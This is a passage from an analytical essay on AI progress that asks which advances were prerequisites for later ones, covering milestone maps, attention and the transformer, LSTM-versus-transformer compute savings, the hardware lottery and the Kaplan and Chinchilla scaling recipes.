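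Component lists are the most accurate of these records about what went into a product, but they don't show what could have been substituted. A cake recipe lists butter even if oil would have worked. Barnett's catalogue of 36 pretraining innovations has the same limitation. Letters and ingredients are also simpler than research ideas because they can be acquired in any order, while many AI ideas have prerequisites of their own.

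### Maps drawn before the advances arrive

All the methods so far start from something that already exists, but a map of future advances has to rely on opinion. *Artificial Canaries* (Cremer and Whittlestone, 2021) proposed a way to collect opinions to give the public and governments early warning of large changes. It called the milestones to watch "canaries", after the birds that warned miners of bad air.

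In this method, experts first name the milestones on the way to some event, then draw arrows between them, and finally pick out the milestones that many others depend on. An arrow from A to B means at least that progress on A will allow further progress on B. The experts can choose a stricter meaning, that A is necessary for B. The looser meaning helps experts agree, but an arrow may then show only that A makes B easier to reach.

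As a trial, they mapped the route to "high-level machine intelligence", an AI system that matches an average adult on the main cognitive abilities needed for economically relevant tasks. Cremer had interviewed 25 experts from computer science, neuroscience and other fields about what prevented the machine learning of the time from getting there. Each limitation became a milestone. The two authors then drew the arrows themselves, without the group discussion that their method calls for, and described the map as far from definitive. They picked three candidates:

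- **Variable binding**, together with representations that keep separate features apart. To bind a variable is to keep track of what a symbol stands for in a particular place. They expected this to underpin grammar, mathematical reasoning, the forming of concepts and flexible memory.
- **Flexible memory**, the ability to store, recognise and reuse knowledge. They expected it to unlock continual learning and the revision of old interpretations.
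- **Positing unobservables**, the ability to use concepts that are not visible in a scene, such as number or intention. They saw it as important for reasoning about causes.

Cremer and Whittlestone look for nodes with many outgoing arrows, and for bottlenecks that no alternative pathway avoids. Looking for bottlenecks comes closer to finding a critical path, because a milestone with many outgoing arrows can still have plenty of slack if everything it leads to also depends on something slower. The map has no durations, so it can't show which milestone will come last. Cremer and Whittlestone suggest adding timescales in future work, because a warning is useful only if there is time to act on it.

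They also note that drawing such a map is risky, because a good map of what AI needs next is a research plan and could speed up the developments it is supposed to warn about. By the critical-path rule, the danger is greatest when the map correctly identifies a critical milestone that researchers had been neglecting.

### Did AI need the milestones on the map?

A prerequisite arrow is a prediction that one milestone will come before another. If the second is reached before the first, the arrow was wrong, or at least not strict. By late 2026, enough had happened to test the three candidates this way.

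AI models can now reason mathematically well enough to settle famous open problems, which is far beyond what an average adult can do. They plainly keep track of variables when they write a proof, so if variable binding means that behaviour, they have met that milestone too. But then the arrow from variable binding to mathematical reasoning is close to true by definition, because doing algebra requires keeping track of what x stands for.

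The map's wording more specifically suggests abstract, discrete representations inside the system, with each feature held separately. It is less clear whether large models have these. Feng and Steinhardt (2023), in *How Do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, found that language models mark an entity and its attributes with matching internal tags, which is a kind of binding. This mechanism emerged from training on text without anyone designing it. So even if the milestone was necessary, researchers didn't have to reach it separately before working on mathematics, and it gave little warning of the abilities that were supposed to follow it, because they arrived together.

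Models seem to have bypassed the third candidate, at least in the form described. The concern was that a system looking at a scene would have to work out for itself that numbers and intentions exist. Human writing already contains words for both, and countless examples of how people reason with them, so a model trained on text learns these concepts from people. Inventing a useful new unobservable is a harder test. Models' work in research mathematics, where a proof may depend on defining the right new object, suggests that they have some of that ability too.

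Flexible memory is the most interesting of the three. A model's weights usually stay fixed between training runs, and an AI agent remembers by writing notes to files and rereading them. This workaround has been good enough for agents to finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Agents are still weak at learning continually from experience, as one would expect given the arrow from flexible memory to continual learning. The experts will have been right that flexible memory is a prerequisite if progress stalls until somebody solves continual learning, but wrong if a system reaches high-level machine intelligence with fixed weights and notes.

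The map was thus better as a list of what AI systems lacked in 2020 than as a guide to the order in which they would gain it. Much larger models and more training partly fixed several faults at once. The interviews made this easy to miss because they asked what was wrong with existing methods, which suggests a separate fix for each fault. A graph would show the shared fix as one node with arrows to many milestones, but the map had no such node. This is only one map, drawn by two people as an illustration, so it is weak evidence about what a full group of experts would produce. But the engineers who developed Lance were working from a definite design and still misjudged what it needed.

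### Forecasts that put every step in a line

Some forecasts of AI progress list the things that AI systems can't yet do, estimate how long each will take, and add up the times. The timelines forecast for the scenario *AI 2027* (2025), by Lifland and colleagues, includes such a method, called "benchmarks and gaps". It starts from the date when AI systems reach the top of a benchmark of research engineering tasks. It then adds time for a series of gaps between the benchmark and real work, such as handling large bodies of code and working without ready-made feedback. The result is a forecast of when an AI system will outperform the best human programmers.

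If each gap is a separate job, adding the times assumes that work on each gap starts only after the previous one is closed. Every step is then critical, with a criticality probability of 1, and saving a month on any step shortens the total by a month. This assumption can change the total a great deal. Suppose there are six independent gaps, each equally likely to take anywhere from 0 to 6 months.

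| | One after another | All at the same time |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to close all six | 18 months | 5.1 months |
| Criticality probability of each gap | 1 | 0.17 |
| Average gain if one gap is already closed | 3 months | 4 days |

AI developers work on many weaknesses at once, and a better base model often reduces several together, so the right-hand column is probably closer to the truth for most such lists. But even the left-hand column's forecast can be too early, because a list can leave out a gap nobody has noticed, as the assurances about Lance did.

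A forecaster can add gaps without assuming that the work is serial by defining each gap as the extra time needed after all the earlier ones have closed. If three abilities develop in parallel and arrive in months 10, 12 and 15, the gaps are 10, 2 and 3 months, which add up to the correct total of 15. A gap is zero if its ability arrives before the one listed ahead of it.

Such a forecast can give the right date and still mislead anyone who uses it to decide what to speed up or slow down. If the first ability arrives 5 months early, in month 5, the second still arrives in month 12, so the gap between them grows from 2 months to 7, and the system with all three abilities still arrives in month 15. Someone who assumed that the later gaps were fixed would wrongly expect the sum to fall from 15 months to 10.

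## Did attention and the transformer hold up what came after?

Researchers at Google published the transformer in June 2017, OpenAI built the first GPT on it a year later, and most large language models still use it. That makes it the obvious candidate for a critical advance, but wide use doesn't show that it determined when later models arrived. Their timing may have depended on the invention of the transformer, or on when enough compute became available, with the transformer only reducing the amount needed.

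### How attention works

In 2014, a neural network for translation had two parts. An encoder read the sentence word by word and compressed it into a list of numbers, and a decoder wrote the translation from that list. The list was the same length whether the sentence had 5 words or 50. In *Neural Machine Translation by Jointly Learning to Align and Translate*, Bahdanau, Cho and Bengio (2014) suspected that this fixed length was a bottleneck and found a way to avoid it.

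Their encoder keeps a separate list of numbers for every word, describing the word and its surroundings. Before the decoder writes each new word, a small network gives every word of the original a score for how relevant it is at that moment. The scores then become weights that add up to 1:

weight of word j = exp(score of j) / sum of exp(score) over all words

Scores of 2, 1 and 0, for example, give weights of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The decoder receives the weighted average of the words' lists. The weights change smoothly with the scores, so training can improve the scoring network along with the rest of the model, and nobody has to label which French word goes with which English one.

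Bahdanau and his co-authors trained networks with and without attention on sentences of up to 50 words. Attention raised the English-to-French BLEU score, which measures overlap with human translations, from 17.8 to 26.8. The network without attention did much worse on long sentences, while the one with attention still translated well even beyond 50 words.

Attention looks like a missing prerequisite for good translation, the task that inspired it, but it may only have made good translation easier to reach. Bahdanau and colleagues mention that Sutskever and colleagues had reported in the same year that an LSTM without attention came close to the best conventional system.

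### What the transformer changed

Recurrent networks, such as the LSTM, pass their memory from word to word, so they can't process word 500 until they have finished word 499. A text of 1,000 words takes 1,000 sequential steps, and extra chips don't reduce that number. Developers can train on many texts at once, but chip memory limits how many.

Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, removed the running memory and let the words of a text attend to each other directly. Each word produces three lists of numbers. Its query represents what it is looking for, its key is what other words' queries are compared with, and its value is the information it passes on. One formula handles all the words together:

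Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ / √d) V

Q, K and V hold the queries, keys and values of all the words. QKᵀ contains the score of every query against every key, and softmax turns the scores into weights. Multiplying by V takes the weighted averages. Longer keys tend to give larger scores, which would put nearly all the weight on one word, and training could then adjust very little. Dividing the scores by √d, where d is the length of a key, prevents this. The original model's keys had 64 numbers, so it divided by 8.

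Each layer runs attention eight times in parallel, with different learned queries, keys and values, then passes each word through a small feed-forward network. The encoder and decoder each stack six such layers. Attention alone does not account for word order, so the model adds numbers to each word's representation to mark its position.

During training the correct text is already known, so the model can predict every word at once, provided a mask hides the words that come later. When it writes new text, it still produces one word at a time.

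| Type of layer | Steps in sequence for n words | Longest route between two words |
|---|---|---|
| Recurrent | grows with n | grows with n |
| Convolutional | constant | grows with n or log n, depending on the design |
| Attention | constant | constant |

The short routes matter because a network learns a connection between distant words more easily when the signal passes through fewer steps. But attention compares every pair of words, so its computation grows with the square of the text's length. For the sentences that models processed in 2017, it still needed less computation than a recurrent layer did.

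The smaller transformer scored 27.3 on English-to-German translation. The best earlier result was 26.4, from an ensemble of networks trained with 23 times as much compute. On English-to-French, the smaller transformer scored 38.1, below several older systems that scored about 40, and only the larger transformer set a record.

### Was the transformer itself waiting for something?

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
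| September 2014 | Attention added to a recurrent translation network |
| March 2015 | A language model built on repeated attention |
| June 2016 | Attention without recurrence, for comparing two sentences |
| June 2017 | The transformer |
| 2018 | The first GPT |

The language model in *End-To-End Memory Networks* (Sukhbaatar, Szlam and colleagues, 2015) did about as well as recurrent networks and LSTMs on two standard tests. *A Decomposable Attention Model for Natural Language Inference* (Parikh, Täckström and colleagues, 2016) came closer to the transformer. It described a network without recurrence that decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. The network matched the accuracy of an LSTM-based network with nine times as many parameters, and it improved further when the words within each sentence could attend to each other. But it used hardly any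 information about word order, and it could only classify sentences, not write them.

One of its creators, Jakob Uszkoreit, later proposed replacing recurrence with attention in the project that became the transformer. The chain from attention in 2014 to the transformer 33 months later is therefore fairly clear.

The transformer also has prerequisites outside this chain. It uses residual connections (December 2015), which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation (July 2016), which rescales the numbers inside the network. If the transformer needed layer normalisation, it couldn't have started before July 2016, a month after the network of Parikh and his co-authors. Having attention earlier would then not have brought the transformer forward.

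If some other way of rescaling would have worked, the next constraint is residual connections, and an earlier start on attention could have brought the transformer forward by about six months. It's hard to know whether another way would have worked, because nobody in 2016 was trying to build a transformer without layer normalisation. Either way, all the listed ingredients were in place about 11 months before the transformer appeared.

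### What people could have used instead

LSTMs with attention were good enough for commercial use before the transformer existed. Google moved its public translation service to such a system in 2016. If the milestone is a useful neural translator, waiting for the transformer can't have delayed it.

Training in parallel didn't depend on the transformer either. Convolutional networks, which process each word together with its neighbours, also handle a whole text at once. One of them, ConvS2S, appeared a month before the transformer and beat Google's LSTM system on English-to-German translation by 25.2 to 24.6, with less than half the training compute. The survey *Recent Trends in Deep Learning Based Natural Language Processing*, first posted in August 2017, covered the transformer alongside convolutional, recurrent and memory networks.

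Researchers had also tried the method behind the first GPT with LSTMs. The method is to train a language model on plain text, then adapt it to a task with few labelled examples. Howard and Ruder did this with an LSTM in ULMFiT, published in January 2018. ELMo, from February 2018, fed information from an LSTM language model into a separate network for each task. Radford, Narasimhan and colleagues introduced the first GPT in *Improving Language Understanding by Generative Pre-Training*. They chose a transformer because they expected it to handle connections over longer distances in text.

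GPT, the transformer trained by Radford and colleagues, scored 72.8 on GLUE, a collection of language tests, while the best LSTM system with ELMo scored 68.9. The LSTM system did better on one of the smaller tests, with 61.7% to GPT's 56.0%. The difference in the overall score can't all be credited to the transformer. GPT was trained on complete books, whereas ELMo was trained on sentences in shuffled order. Radford and colleagues also adapted the whole network to each task, with few added parts.

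Recurrent networks have since returned. RWKV and Mamba (both 2023) and xLSTM (2024) update their memory simply enough that a computer can calculate many steps at once, so most of their training can run in parallel. Gu and Dao reported that Mamba matched transformers twice its size at language modelling. Other models, such as Jamba (2024) and Kimi Linear (2025), mix recurrent layers with attention.

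These models show that a good language model can do without most or all of the transformer's attention. They are weaker evidence about what people would have had in 2018, because their designers could draw on years of experience training large transformers and on chips and software made for them. The hybrids suggest that developers still find it hard to give up attention completely.

### How much compute the transformer saves

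To measure the difference, Gundlach and colleagues trained LSTMs and transformers of increasing size on the same web text. The transformers had about 1.6 to 29 million parameters and the LSTMs about 1.6 to 20.5 million. The LSTMs had one layer because a second layer made them worse at every size tested. For each design, they tried eight learning rates (the size of the adjustments made during training) at each of eleven sizes.

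Even a perfect model makes some prediction errors, because text is partly unpredictable. They put this floor at 1.9 and fitted curves to the error above it, where C is training compute:

LSTM: error above the floor = 39.7 × C^(−0.067)

Transformer: error above the floor = 86.2 × C^(−0.093)

The transformer's error falls faster than the LSTM's as compute grows. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to get within 3.4 of the floor, and 29 times as much to get within 2.5. Extending the curves to the compute of 2017 gives a ratio of about 77. Given the two exponents, this ratio nearly doubles each time the LSTM's compute grows tenfold (10^(1 − 0.067/0.093) ≈ 1.9).

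The later refinements to the transformer show no such pattern. With four of its components put back to roughly their 2017 form, the exponent was 0.089 instead of 0.093. Tested one at a time on a small model, most changes saved little:

| Change | Compute-equivalent gain |
|---|---|
| Normalising before each part of a layer instead of after it | 1.87 |
| The AdamW training method instead of plain gradient descent | 1.67 |
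| Rotary position markers instead of the original ones | 1.44 |
| SwiGLU instead of GELU units | 1.17 |
| A different schedule for the learning rate | under 1.05 |

These gains overlap, so multiplying them would exaggerate their combined effect.

Gundlach and his co-authors then projected the curves to 2023 compute levels, where they estimate a total gain of 3,360-fold over the LSTM. The move from the LSTM to a transformer trained with Kaplan's scaling recipe contributes a factor of 352, and the change to Hoffmann's recipe contributes another factor of 3.7. On a logarithmic scale, which counts every doubling equally, these two scale-dependent changes make up 88% of the total, and the transformer alone makes up 72%.

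The projection extends to more than ten thousand times the compute of any run in the experiment, so small errors in the slopes would change the total a lot. If the difference between the two slopes were 25% smaller, the total would be 485; if it were 25% larger, 35,860, assuming the curves are right at 10^16 operations. An earlier version of the paper gave somewhat different figures for the transformer's advantage, which Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) quotes as 6, 28 and 91.

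The choice of LSTM may matter more. A single layer was best for these small models, but Google's 2016 translation system stacked eight LSTM layers in its encoder alone. A better-designed large LSTM might follow a steeper curve. During training, the LSTM's corrections also reached back only 32 tokens (words or pieces of words), which may have hurt it. But the training passages were only 128 tokens long, which gave the transformer little chance to use its advantage over long distances. Gundlach and his co-authors found very little earlier work on scaling up LSTMs, and say that better settings could narrow the gap.

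### Why other estimates differ

*Algorithmic progress in language models* used published results instead of new experiments to estimate the gain. It compared 103 transformers with 127 other models, mostly recurrent ones, and got a median of 7.2, with a 95% range of 3.3 to 45.7.

Its formula assumes that using a transformer cuts the error by the same percentage at every scale (4.6% in the main estimate). The estimated gain therefore hardly changes with compute, rising from 6.6 at 10^22 operations to 7.2 at 10^25. The experiments with small models, however, point to a gain in the hundreds at 10^22. Because the formula can't detect an advantage that keeps growing, its results aren't evidence against one.

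Other studies disagree on whether the choice of network changes the slope. Gundlach and his co-authors cite Droppo and Elibol, who found steeper curves for transformers than for LSTMs in speech recognition, but also studies in which different designs had nearly the same slope. They also cite *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, which put the gain from the transformer at 20 to 50 for runs of about 10^19 operations. The advantage probably grows with scale, but I wouldn't rely on that figure far beyond the scale of the experiments.

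Published results also make it hard to tell whether better algorithms or more compute improved newer models, because these tend to have both. Whitfill argued in 2025 that correcting for this might cut the paper's estimate of overall algorithmic progress about tenfold. An experiment that trains both designs on the same text avoids this problem.

### What the saving is worth in years

With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, these savings convert into time as follows:

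| Estimate | Gain | Years of compute growth |
|---|---|---|
| Gundlach and colleagues, higher error | 7.9 | 1.5 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, lower error | 29 | 2.4 |
| Gundlach and colleagues, extended to 2017 compute | 77 | 3.1 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, low end | 3.3 | 0.8 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, median | 7.2 | 1.4 |
| *Algorithmic progress in language models*, high end | 45.7 | 2.7 |

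The estimates disagree less in years than they do as multiples, because a gain ten times as large is worth only 1.6 years more.

The 77-fold figure means that a transformer could match an LSTM trained with 2017 compute using 1/77 as much, about what people used in 2014. An LSTM would need more than 77 times the compute to match a 2017 transformer, because the gap widens as the LSTM grows. With the fitted slopes, it would need 77^(0.093/0.067), or about 400 times as much, which is 4.3 years of growth in compute. The delay would be longer for later, larger transformers.

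All of these are estimates of how much the field would have lost if it had never had the transformer. They don't show how much it would have gained from having the transformer in 2015, which depends on what people could have done with one in 2015 and 2016, not on how well LSTMs scale.

They probably exaggerate even the delay from losing the transformer, since someone else would likely have found it. Forethought argues that a design becomes harder to miss as its advantage grows. With the compute of 2026, even a badly built transformer would beat an LSTM so clearly that researchers could hardly miss it for long. Several groups were also already replacing recurrence with attention or convolution between 2015 and 2017. If one of them had found an equally good design in 2019, losing the 2017 paper would have delayed progress by at most two years, plus the time the new design took to spread.

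### Necessary, or only cheaper?

Some evidence suggests that the transformer only reduced the compute needed for later advances. The LSTM kept improving with more compute throughout the experiments, with no sign of levelling off. If that trend continues beyond the range tested, an LSTM could eventually have reached the prediction error of any later transformer. LSTM language models were also already proving useful for other tasks in early 2018.

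But no laboratory in 2018 could have made its largest training run 400 times larger, so anyone who wanted that performance that year needed the transformer in practice. With a 400-fold saving in compute, a missing transformer could hold up a milestone for about four years.

The figures may understate how necessary the transformer was, partly because they count operations rather than time. A chip training an LSTM spends part of its time waiting for the previous word to be processed, so each operation takes longer on average than in a transformer. Much of the growth in training compute came from using more chips at once, and LSTMs are badly suited to that. Researchers with only LSTMs might therefore have taken longer than 4.3 years to carry out 400 times as many operations.

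The other reason is that average prediction error may not capture the ability a particular milestone depends on. *Algorithmic progress in language models* notes that the transformer's advantage may be larger on texts of more than 1,000 tokens. A chat assistant has to use instructions from much earlier in a conversation, and an LSTM with the same average error might still be bad at that. Nobody has built an LSTM large enough to test this.

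The transformer seems to have saved a great deal of compute. I would treat it as necessary for any language model that used most of the compute its developers could afford in the years after 2017, and as convenient but not necessary for translation services and small models. Waiting for it may or may not have delayed any of these systems, because a necessary idea that arrives before the required compute could have come somewhat later without causing a delay.

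### What an earlier transformer would have met

The original transformer needed little compute. Vaswani and colleagues trained it on one machine with eight P100 chips. They also estimate the speeds of several older chips, which readers can use to work out how long the same training would have taken on them.

| Chip | Year of release | Speed (trillion operations per second) | Smaller model | Larger model |
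|---|---|---|---|---|
| P100 | 2016 | 9.5 | 12 hours | 3.5 days |
| M40 | 2015 | 6.0 | 19 hours | 5.5 days |
| K80 | 2014 | 2.8 | 41 hours | 12 days |
| K40 | 2013 | 3.7 | 31 hours | 9 days |

Older chips had less memory, so the real training times might have been somewhat longer. But in 2014 researchers were already training translation networks for five days. They could have trained a transformer then, and it would have set translation records. Compute therefore had years of slack for that milestone, and inventing the transformer earlier would have brought the record forward by about the same amount of time.

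Researchers also didn't need a large computer to see that the transformer worked. Josephson argued in *How Fast Can Algorithms Advance Capabilities* that the most valuable advances took large amounts of compute to develop and test. One commenter replied that the transformer's published experiments used only about 10^19 operations, roughly a ten-millionth of what the largest training runs of 2025 used, and that the first promising results probably took even fewer. The reply seems right about the transformer, whose discovery was delayed by a lack of ideas and of attention to them rather than a lack of chips.

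It is harder to tell whether the transformer held up the first GPT. GPT came a year after the transformer, but it also depended on knowing how to adapt a language model to other tasks. Radford and his co-authors wrote that researchers still disagreed about the best training objective and the best way to transfer what a model had learned. ULMFiT, which adapted an LSTM language model to text classification, had appeared only months earlier. If the transformer had come in June 2016, GPT might have come up to a year sooner, or it might still have had to wait for the work on pretraining, which LSTM researchers were doing independently of the transformer.

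If the transformer had come earlier, there would have been too little compute to train much larger models with it. At 4.1-fold growth a year, training runs in 2014 had about 1/69 of the compute of those in 2017. A model that needed 2020's compute even with a transformer would still have had to wait until 2020. Moving the transformer from 2017 to 2014 would only have added three years of slack between the transformer and that model.

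This assumes that compute would have grown at the same pace regardless, which may be wrong. *Algorithmic progress in language models* suggests that its estimate could be too low if the transformer also gave people a productive way to use more compute. Companies buy more chips when larger models are clearly worth having, and transformers turned extra compute into better language models more reliably than LSTMs did. If companies had raised their spending six months earlier because of a transformer in 2014, the large models would have come up to six months earlier too, which is still much less than the three-year head start.

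## Was progress waiting for scaling recipes or for computers?

A transformer invented in 2014 would have come years before anyone had the compute for the large models that followed. Compute is a prerequisite too, and when enough becomes available depends partly on the price of a calculation, which chip makers largely determine and a new AI idea hardly changes. It also depends on how much somebody will spend on a single training run, which a promising idea can change quickly. Barnett cites an estimate that each year a dollar buys about 1.3 times as much computing power as the year before. Training compute has grown about 4.1-fold a year, so most of the growth has come from larger budgets.

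### Image recognition in 2012

In 2012 a deep neural network won the annual contest to recognise objects in ImageNet, a collection of more than a million labelled photographs, by a wide margin. Most of the ideas behind it were decades old. Hooker (2020), in *The Hardware Lottery*, gives the dates of all but the last of these ingredients:

| Ingredient | Date |
|---|---|
| Backpropagation, the method for working out how to adjust each parameter | 1963, reinvented in 1976 and 1988 |
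| Convolutional networks, which look for the same small patterns all over an image | 1982 |
| Convolutional networks trained with backpropagation | 1989 |
| Neural networks trained on graphics processors | 2004 to 2010 |
| ImageNet | 2009 |

Hooker blames the delay largely on hardware. Training a network with many layers takes a huge number of simple multiplications. An ordinary processor fetched data through one narrow channel and handled instructions one after another, so it spent much of its time waiting for memory. Graphics processors (GPUs) do many simple calculations at once, but companies had developed them for games and films.

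Hooker's term "hardware lottery" describes cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, not because it is better than its rivals. Neural-network researchers could do little to get better hardware sooner. Several groups built specialized machines in the 1980s and 1990s, but without a consumer market nobody could afford to keep improving them. Hooker estimates that a new generation of chip costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two to three years to develop. If researchers had trained convolutional networks with backpropagation in 1979 instead of 1989, they would probably have waited ten years longer for suitable hardware.

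People were training neural networks on GPUs five years before ImageNet existed, so the dates don't show that GPUs were the last thing missing. The GPUs of 2004 were also much slower than those of 2012, so there is no single date when researchers had enough compute. Fast GPUs in 1995 would have made many experiments possible, but researchers would still have needed a large set of labelled photographs.

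GPUs weren't necessary for everyone either. In 2012 Google researchers used 16,000 CPU cores to train a network that classified cats. A year later another group did the same task with two CPU cores and four GPUs. GPUs only made such work cheaper for a company as rich as Google, but a university group might not have been able to afford it without them.

The main objection to the hardware lottery is that it's hard to test. Hooker concedes that it is hard to tell whether an idea would have succeeded on different hardware. One of her modern examples is the capsule network, an image-recognition design that runs reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on GPUs. It may be a good idea on the wrong machines or a weaker idea, and nobody will know unless somebody pays for suitable hardware. Convolutional networks are a more convincing example because they eventually succeeded, but that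 also makes them unrepresentative.

*First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) objects that researchers can also influence hardware by writing algorithms for new kinds of chips before they are widely available, which helps create a market for those chips. This was hardly possible in 1990 but is realistic now that AI companies buy chips in huge numbers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) adds that the hardware lottery can speed up progress as well as delay it, because it concentrates effort on methods that work on existing machines.

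### What the scaling recipes recommended

By 2017 researchers had both GPUs and the transformer, and the next candidate for a missing idea was a rule for using more compute well. Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, spent about 50 years of GPU time at the Chinese company Baidu measuring how error falls as training data grows. They found smooth curves in translation, language modelling, image recognition and speech recognition. For language models built from LSTMs, the results were

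error ∝ D^(−0.066) and best model size ∝ D^0.69

where D is the amount of training data. With so small an exponent, cutting the error by 10% takes about five times as much text. They also warned that some training runs would take "months or years of critical path compute time", so they already regarded compute as a limit.

Their second formula gives the best model for a fixed dataset. A developer with a fixed amount of compute must instead decide how to divide it between a larger model and more data. *A Constructive Prediction of the Generalization Error Across Scales* (2019) noted that earlier work had shown such curves existed but had given no way to predict how well a particular model would do.

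Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, supplied a rule for transformers. With N for the number of parameters and C for training compute, they found

N ∝ C^0.73 and D ∝ C^0.27

"Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models" (January 2020) concluded that developers should train very large models on fairly little data and stop long before the models finish improving. Four months later, OpenAI published GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens, or 1.7 tokens per parameter.

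Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 models and found instead that

N ∝ C^0.5 and D ∝ C^0.5

| With 10 times the compute | Model size | Training data |
|---|---|---|
| Kaplan and colleagues | 5.5× | 1.8× |
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 3.2× | 3.2× |

Hoffmann's team tested the rule with Chinchilla, a model of 70 billion parameters trained on 1.4 trillion tokens, or 20 per parameter. It used about as much compute as Gopher, a 280-billion-parameter model trained on 300 billion tokens, and clearly beat it on a wide range of tests.

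Developers soon moved past 20 tokens per parameter. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that Llama 3 70B trained on 15 trillion tokens, more than ten times as many per parameter as Chinchilla. A smaller model takes less compute to run, so training it for longer can reduce total compute if many people use it. In one calculation from *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal* (2024), a developer who expects heavy use saves 28% of the compute for training and use combined by training a model less than half the size on 2.84 times the data. The best recipe therefore depends on whether the milestone is the most capable model for a given training budget or an assistant that millions of people can afford to use.

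### Why the first rule was wrong

*Resolving Discrepancies in Compute-Optimal Scaling of Language Models* (Porian, Wortsman and colleagues, 2024) reproduced Kaplan's set-up, then corrected it one step at a time. The scaling exponent measures how fast the best model size grows with compute.

| Set-up | Exponent for model size |
|---|---|
| Close to Kaplan's | 0.84 |
| Counting the compute in the network's last layer | 0.71 |
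| Shortening the warm-up | 0.60 |
| Matching the learning-rate schedule to each run's length | 0.57 |
| Tuning the optimiser for each model size (without that schedule) | 0.50 |

Kaplan's team had left the last layer, which turns the network's internal numbers into word probabilities, out of its compute count. This makes little difference for large models but misses most of the compute in the smallest ones. The warm-up, the start of training when adjustments to the parameters are deliberately small, lasted 1.6 billion tokens for every model. Small models needed extra data just to get through it, so larger models seemed to need relatively little extra data.

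*Reconciling Kaplan and Chinchilla Scaling Laws* (Pearce and Song, 2024) gives a simpler explanation for most of the gap. Kaplan's team did not count the parameters that represent the vocabulary, and studied models small enough for this to matter. Applying both choices to Hoffmann's fitted curve gives an exponent of 0.74 to 0.78, close to Kaplan's 0.73. Both papers reject Hoffmann's own explanation, which attributed the gap to the learning-rate schedule.

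Porian's largest model had 901 million parameters, fewer than Kaplan's largest, and no measurement used more than about 1/12,000 of GPT-3's training compute. So researchers in 2020 had enough compute to find the better rule, although Porian's team had the advantage of knowing which answer to look for.

### What the error cost

Hoffmann's team also fitted a formula for prediction error:

error = 1.69 + 406.4/N^0.34 + 410.7/D^0.28

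The first term is the error that no model can avoid, the second comes from the model's limited size, and the third comes from limited data.

| Model | Tokens per parameter | Error from limited size | Error from limited data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 1.7 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| Gopher | 1.1 | 0.05 | 0.25 |
| Chinchilla | 20 | 0.08 | 0.16 |

Most of Gopher's compute went to reducing a part of the error that was already small. By this formula, a well-balanced model could have matched Gopher with a quarter of the compute, and GPT-3 with a third. Researchers at Epoch AI later corrected the fit. With their constants, which Pearce and Song quote, better balance reduces the compute needed by a factor of only 2.0 for Gopher and 1.6 for GPT-3. With compute growing 4.1-fold a year, the poor balance set GPT-3 back by the equivalent of 4 to 9 months of growth.

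Gundlach and colleagues estimate the cost to a developer who followed Kaplan's rule exactly. Their formula gives these factors:

| Training compute (operations) | Compute wasted by following Kaplan's rule |
|---|---|
| 10^19 | 1.0× (almost none) |
| 10^21 | 1.8× |
| 1.3 × 10^22 (their figure for 2023) | 3.7× |
| 3.1 × 10^23 (GPT-3) | 11× |

The 3.7-fold figure is equivalent to 11 months of compute growth. Its source cautions that it's often unclear which recipe developers used. For GPT-3's compute budget, for example, Kaplan's rule calls for about 510 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, but OpenAI trained a model a third of that size on three times as much text. This avoided most of the waste that following the rule would have caused. Kaplan's paper had noted that hardware constraints usually lead people to train smaller models for longer than the rule suggests.

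Even a large departure from the best balance of parameters and training text raises a model's error only a little, which *Cerebras-GPT* (2023) calls surprising. With GPT-3's compute, the better rule gives about 50 billion parameters and a trillion tokens, so OpenAI would also have had to collect more than three times as much text before training could start.

### Did the large runs wait for a recipe?

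Developers were building much larger transformers before Kaplan's paper gave the first published scaling rule for them in January 2020. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), the paper that introduced GPT-3, lists transformer language models that grew from 100 million parameters in 2018 to 11 billion in 2019. GPT-3 also succeeded even though the recipe of its time was wrong, so a correct recipe can't have been a prerequisite for it.

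Kaplan's work may still have mattered by making a large training run look like a safe investment. All ten of its authors also worked on GPT-3, so OpenAI must have known the results before they were public. Brown's team cites the smooth improvement with scale as a reason to expect larger models to be better at learning a task from a few examples in the prompt. They then trained a model with ten times as many parameters as the largest comparable model at the time.

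Cheaper computers explain little of that jump. If a dollar buys 1.3 times as much compute each year, a run of GPT-3's size would have cost about 1.7 times as much in 2018 as in 2020. A large company could have paid that if it had been confident of the result. Hestness's curves were available by then, but they gave only weak encouragement because they came mostly from LSTMs, showed how slowly error falls, and didn't show which useful abilities a lower error would bring.

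Developers may also have lacked the engineering methods to train a model as large as GPT-3. Its 175 billion parameters are far too many for the memory of one chip, so developers have to split the model across many. Barnett's catalogue of innovations dates three important methods for large-scale training to November 2018, September 2019 and October 2019. If GPT-3 needed something like the two later methods, developers who were already confident in 2018 would have built it months earlier at most, unless their confidence had also led them to develop the methods sooner.

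The evidence therefore suggests that progress was waiting for confidence and engineering more than for a scaling recipe or cheaper chips. It can't separate confidence from money, because a company that expects scaling to work will also find the budget. Later models fit this account too. Jurassic, Gopher and Megatron-Turing NLG ranged from 178 to 530 billion parameters, but all were trained on about 300 billion tokens or slightly fewer, like GPT-3. Their developers seem to have copied GPT-3 at least as much as they followed a formula.

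### Finding ideas takes compute too

Some ideas need compute before anyone can discover them or show that they work. Barnett added up the compute used in the original papers' experiments for the 36 innovations in the catalogue.

| Innovation | Year | Operations in the paper's experiments |
|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 2017 | 4 × 10^19 |
| FlashAttention (a faster way to compute attention) | 2022 | 6 × 10^20 |
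| Hoffmann's scaling recipe | 2022 | 1 × 10^23 |
| DeepSeek's compressed form of attention | 2024 | 1.6 × 10^23 |
| Predicting several tokens at once | 2024 | 3.9 × 10^23 |

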